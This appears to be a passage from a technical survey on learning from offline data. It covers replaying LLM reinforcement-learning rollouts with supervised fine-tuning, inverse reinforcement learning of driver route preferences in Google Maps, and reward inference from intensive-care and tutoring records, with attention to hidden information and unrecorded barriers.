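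Later studies also found that training on a model's own responses helps. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared offline training with fully online training and with semi-online training, in which the model that writes the responses is updated only periodically. Online and semi-online training performed similarly on math problems with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions, and both strongly outperformed offline training. The responses therefore don't have to come from the latest version of the model.

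*CroCo* (2026) changed the source of the responses and kept the rest of the procedure the same. EuroLLM-9B improved on its baseline in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on responses from aya-3B, its gains never exceeded 1.7 points and were often close to zero or slightly negative. aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. The study attributes the gap to the source of the responses rather than their quality, because the effect appears regardless of which model supplies the outside responses. But responses that help a model with 3 billion parameters may still be too weak to help one with 9 billion.

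A fixed, offline dataset can also contain the learner's own responses. *OffSeeker* (2026) samples several attempts at each research task from its SFT model and has another language model score them. It then pairs the two best attempts with the two worst and trains with DPO on about 21,000 such pairs. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that sampling also has limits, because online preference training can only improve on responses that the learner produces.

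### Replaying an online run

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, November 2026) tested how much of an online run's progress a new learner can recover from the run's archived responses, or rollouts. In the main experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained on math problems for 1,000 steps. At each step it wrote 16 responses to each of 256 problems. The rewards came from a program that marked each answer right or wrong, not from a learned preference model.

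Repeating the original updates on the archive raised accuracy at first, but accuracy then fell almost to zero within 100 steps. The updates subtract the average success rate from each reward, which makes no difference on average while a model trains on its own responses. But once the new model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses, this subtraction pushes the two further apart.

Sheng and colleagues then used ordinary SFT instead, starting from the same base model and making one update on each batch in chronological order. They trained on all responses, right and wrong, without rewards. Throughout training, the new model's scores on three question-answering benchmarks and a set of logic puzzles stayed, on average, within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the online run's.

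This works because SFT moves the model toward the policy that produced the current batch. Suppose the original model solved 57% of problems at the start of training and 71% at the end. Copying a large enough sample of its late responses, including the mistakes, produces a model that solves about 71%. The rewards have already influenced which responses the original model writes, so the new model doesn't need them.

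The order of the batches matters for the same reason. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the online run raised accuracy from 57% to 71%. When the new model trained on the batches in reverse order, it reached 70% after 100 updates and then fell back to about 57% as it copied earlier and earlier responses. Shuffling the batches gave a result in between.

Training on only the end of the archive was often enough to reach the final performance. On two math benchmarks and the logic puzzles, repeated updates on the last of the 1,000 batches came within 1 percentage point of the online result. The last batch alone was not enough for a smaller model on easier math problems, which needed the last 50, or in a maze task, where the last 10 were enough.

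This seems to contradict the finding of Tang and colleagues that data from a strong online policy barely helped an offline learner, but much of the difference probably comes from the loss functions. SFT trains the model to match how often the strong policy gives each response, while their main loss used only differences within pairs. The tasks and models also differed.

The last batch contains only 0.1% of the responses, but producing it took 999 earlier rounds of sampling and checking. Over the whole run, the program marked about 4.1 million responses. The original learner used these marks to improve its responses, and the new learner copied the result.

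A log collected independently of the learner may not contain the result of such a search. If the model that generated the log solves 57% of problems, SFT on all its responses will tend to produce a model that also solves about 57%, however long the log is. Copying a model that solves 71% may work well, as it did when Sheng and colleagues trained a smaller model on the larger one's responses, but someone must already have found a policy that good. The log also doesn't show how the checking program would grade a response that the original learner never tried.

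## Reward learning from records of real behavior

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the expert's reward and could check the learned reward against it. Nobody knows the true rewards that commuters and doctors act on, so researchers who learn from records of their behavior can test only whether a learned reward predicts what people do, or whether acting on it leads to good results.

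### Routes in Google Maps

Matt Barnes and co-authors at Google learned rewards from drivers' trips in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which they believe is the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting. They model the world's roads as a network of 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto another segment. The reward depends on features such as distance, speed limit, road surface and the travel time predicted from past traffic.

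The demonstrations are de-identified trips that people made over two weeks while using the app's navigation. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths. They trained on 110 million trips and validated on 10 million from other dates.

Planning takes a lot of computation because each destination is a new planning problem, and maximum-entropy IRL has to consider every possible route to it. The researchers' method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), considers every possibility only for the first H steps away from the demonstrated route, then assumes that the driver takes the single best route. With H = 10, it trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL and was slightly more accurate. Training the worldwide model still took 1.4 years of processor time.

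The main baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows how often the suggested route matched the driver's exactly.

| Area and method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Nine metropolitan areas: fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Nine areas: hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Nine areas: RHIP, linear reward | 45.5% | 49.4% |
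| Nine areas: RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Nine areas: RHIP, neural network and a parameter for every link | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Nine areas: maximum entropy, same reward model | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Worldwide: hand-tuned penalties | 42.8% | No data |
| Worldwide: RHIP, neural network and a parameter for every link | 49.6% | No data |

The researchers report relative improvements of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers over the hand-tuned baseline. They call both figures global, but they had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so the 24.1% appears to come from the nine areas.

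Most of the improvement comes from giving every link in the network its own parameter, which brings the total to 360 million. In the nine areas, a linear reward raised the match rate for cars by 2.8 percentage points, and the full model raised it by 7.6. Replacing maximum-entropy planning with RHIP added only 0.2 points.

Many of the largest link parameters correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is almost never closed, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. In the recorded trips, people drove through anyway, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that link. This adjustment improves the route, but it is weak evidence of what drivers in Nottingham want.

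The match rate is also an imperfect measure of preference. Everyone in the dataset was using navigation, so the app had already suggested a route, and some people probably took it only for that reason. The learned reward may therefore partly reflect the older system's suggestions.

Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reports, without giving figures, that the model also improved routes in live A/B experiments, which compare versions of a product on real users. The system computes the rewards for the whole road network in one batch and stores them. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary graph search finds the route with the highest total reward.

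### What the road map supplies

An offline learner usually needs a log that covers the alternatives to the expert's choices. When the expert is a driver choosing a route, a road map supplies much of this information, because it shows how long each road is and where it leads, even if nobody in the log takes it. The learner can therefore calculate the best route under any candidate reward, and it needs the logged trips only as evidence of what drivers prefer.

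The road network also makes potential shaping harmless. In Google's model, a turn always leads to the same segment, so shaping adds the same total to every route between two places. It therefore doesn't change which route is best, even after the city closes a road. Shaping caused trouble in the commute example because a driver who chose the bridge could find it clear or jammed, and the odds changed.

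Drivers travelling between millions of places also face many different trade-offs, which helps to separate, for example, a dislike of delay from a dislike of tolls. The learned reward then works for a new destination, because only the end point changes.

The map leaves out some things that matter to drivers, such as how much travel times vary. The model uses a predicted travel time in place of random traffic, so it treats a bridge that jams one evening in five as a road that always takes 26 minutes. A driver who takes the 30-minute valley road because a jam on the bridge would make her late would look as if she dislikes tolls.

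### Two readings of the same hospital records

A hospital log shows what happened after the treatment a patient received, but not what another treatment would have done, and trying the other treatment may harm the patient. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026), which concerns life support for children, calls active interaction ethically and practically impossible in that setting. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) likewise describes clinical learning as offline, with no safe way to explore new actions.

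Researchers have used IRL on intensive care records for years. For example, *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) inferred rewards from decisions about sedation and when to take patients off a ventilator. More recent work has concentrated on the problem that doctors often know things the records omit.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the log omits information that doctors used. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the log does not include blood pressure. A standard IRL method would rate B as better and treat the decisions to give A as mistakes. Under the maximum-entropy model, B's reward would be higher by log 3, or about 1.1, for every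 patient. An agent that maximized this reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

Benac and colleagues studied 1,684 intensive care stays of adults with low blood pressure, from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Each hour, the clinicians chose a drug that raises blood pressure, extra fluid, both or neither. The method first learns a single neural-network reward for all stays. It then holds this reward fixed and searches for the smallest adjustments to each stay's rewards that make the clinicians' actions look close to optimal. Large adjustments suggest that a lot of information may be missing.

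| Information given to the learner | Actions matched, shared reward | Actions matched, with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.6 |
| All 14 measurements and time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.6 |

The adjustments shrank when the learner received useful measurements, but not when it received weakly predictive ones. In a cancer simulator where the researchers had deliberately hidden some variables, the adjustments grew with the amount of missing information. These results support using the size of the adjustments as a relative measure of missing information.

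The rise from 63% to 89% is much weaker evidence that the clinicians had hidden information, because the method fits its adjustments to the same actions that it then has to match. Each stay has 120 adjustable numbers, one for each of four treatments in each of 30 regions of the patient data, and only about 60 recorded decisions. A penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but a model this flexible could also fit decisions that were simply inconsistent. Benac and colleagues assume that the clinicians acted almost optimally and ask how much information would have to be missing for that to be true.

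Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, started from the opposite assumption. They also used MIMIC-IV, with 4,488 patients who had low blood pressure and 6,224 who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states per condition and learned a reward for each state. The rewards for low blood pressure look medically sensible. Lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, averaged 4.53 mmol/L in the 25 states with the lowest rewards and 1.95 in the 25 with the highest.

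Bovenzi and colleagues then treated departures from the consensus as poor decisions, removed the half of the stays that departed the most, and learned the reward again. The removed stays were not significantly associated with death in the hospital for either condition. They point out that death is a crude measure of care, but the result does not support the view that these decisions were mistakes.

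Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both studies, but the same departure from the consensus counts as a mistake in one and as a sign of missing information in the other. Readers can't tell from the log which interpretation is right. Bovenzi and colleagues report that Black patients with low blood pressure would gain more from consensus treatment than white patients would, which may mean that Black patients receive worse care. But they measure the gain with the learned reward, which could be wrong for any group whose doctors relied more on unrecorded information.

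### Estimated and measured outcomes

Researchers can estimate how patients would do under a policy trained on a learned reward, as well as check whether the reward predicts doctors' decisions. Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, did this with records of 12,305 patients with sepsis and 1,601 with diabetes. They worked with clinicians to write rules that identify poor decisions. One rule flags a treatment if the patient's condition then worsened more than the average for similar patients. They used the flagged decisions to build a good, a mixed and a poor policy, and fitted a reward that ranks the three in that order. The reward therefore reflects the rules as well as the doctors' behavior.

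For sepsis, Perera and colleagues estimate a mortality of 11.9% under the policy trained on this reward, compared with 14.8% for the best earlier method and 21.4% under the clinicians. No patient was treated under the new policy. They derived the mortality figures from past records by grouping patients by expected return and counting the deaths in each group. Less severely ill patients may have both higher returns and fewer deaths, whatever the treatment. The new policy also often differed from the clinicians' decisions, and the estimate of its return had an effective sample size of 860, compared with 37,915 for the clinicians. Perera and colleagues call for prospective trials.

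Classrooms allow such trials at much lower risk. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) tested a policy learned from student logs in a computer tutor for probability. Students chose how to work on each problem, and the policy stepped in only when it disagreed. These students scored significantly higher on the final test than a group with similar starting scores whose tutor gave no adaptive guidance. After adjustment for starting scores, they also did better than students whose tutor used a reinforcement learning policy that was trained on far more data and overrode students' choices more than twice as often. The trial is good evidence that a policy learned offline can help students, but it did not test whether an inferred reward describes what they want.

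Google's rewards and Islam's policy both came from stored records. Neither account describes a reward that changed during operation, so neither provides field evidence for streaming IRL. The robot that learned from patrolling guards under a deadline did so only in simulation.

### Barriers that look like preferences

In Spokane, the map showed a road as open although flexible posts blocked it. Drivers went another way, and Google's model learned a large negative reward for the blocked link. While the posts are there, this works as well for directions as correcting the map. But if the city removed them, the model would still route drivers away from the road, because the learned reward treats the blockage as a driver preference.

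Hospitals have barriers too, such as a protocol that forbids a drug or a pharmacy that has run out of it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer such constraints from demonstrations. According to *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these methods assume the learner already knows the reward, whereas IRL assumes there are no constraints.

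Suppose the city has widened the toll bridge, and a driver takes the valley road ten evenings in a row. If the learner is given her reward, which depends only on time with the weight of −1.25 from the first section, it predicts that she will take the bridge on 78% of evenings. Ten evenings on the valley road would then be very strong evidence that something prevents her from using the bridge. If her reward is unknown, a strong dislike of tolls explains the ten evenings equally well.

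Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give two exploration algorithms for inferring constraints, with bounds on the number of samples they need. In Spokane, exploration would have revealed the posts on the first attempt to drive through. Exploration is less useful if the barrier is a rule that binds the expert but not the learner.

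### What interaction and questions could settle

Collecting more records of the same kind would not answer the questions in the table. Some of these questions require acting in the environment, and others require querying an expert.

| Question | Acting in the environment | Querying the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Did the doctor use information that the log omits? | Helps only if the learner can measure it | Helps if both see the same information |
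| Does a barrier keep the driver off the road? | Reveals physical barriers | Can also reveal rules and habits |
| What would an untried treatment do? | A trial can show this | Gives only the doctor's expectation |
| Which of two known outcomes would the doctor prefer? | Does not help | Helps |

A researcher could test for hidden information by giving several doctors the same written case and asking each for a treatment. If they agree on cases where the log shows disagreement, the log probably omits something they use at the bedside. If they still disagree, missing information about the patient cannot fully explain the disagreement. The researcher could test for a suspected barrier by asking what the expert would do without it.

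Written cases put no patient at risk, so hospitals could use them where exploration is unacceptable. But doctors may choose differently on paper than they do with a patient in front of them and little time to decide.
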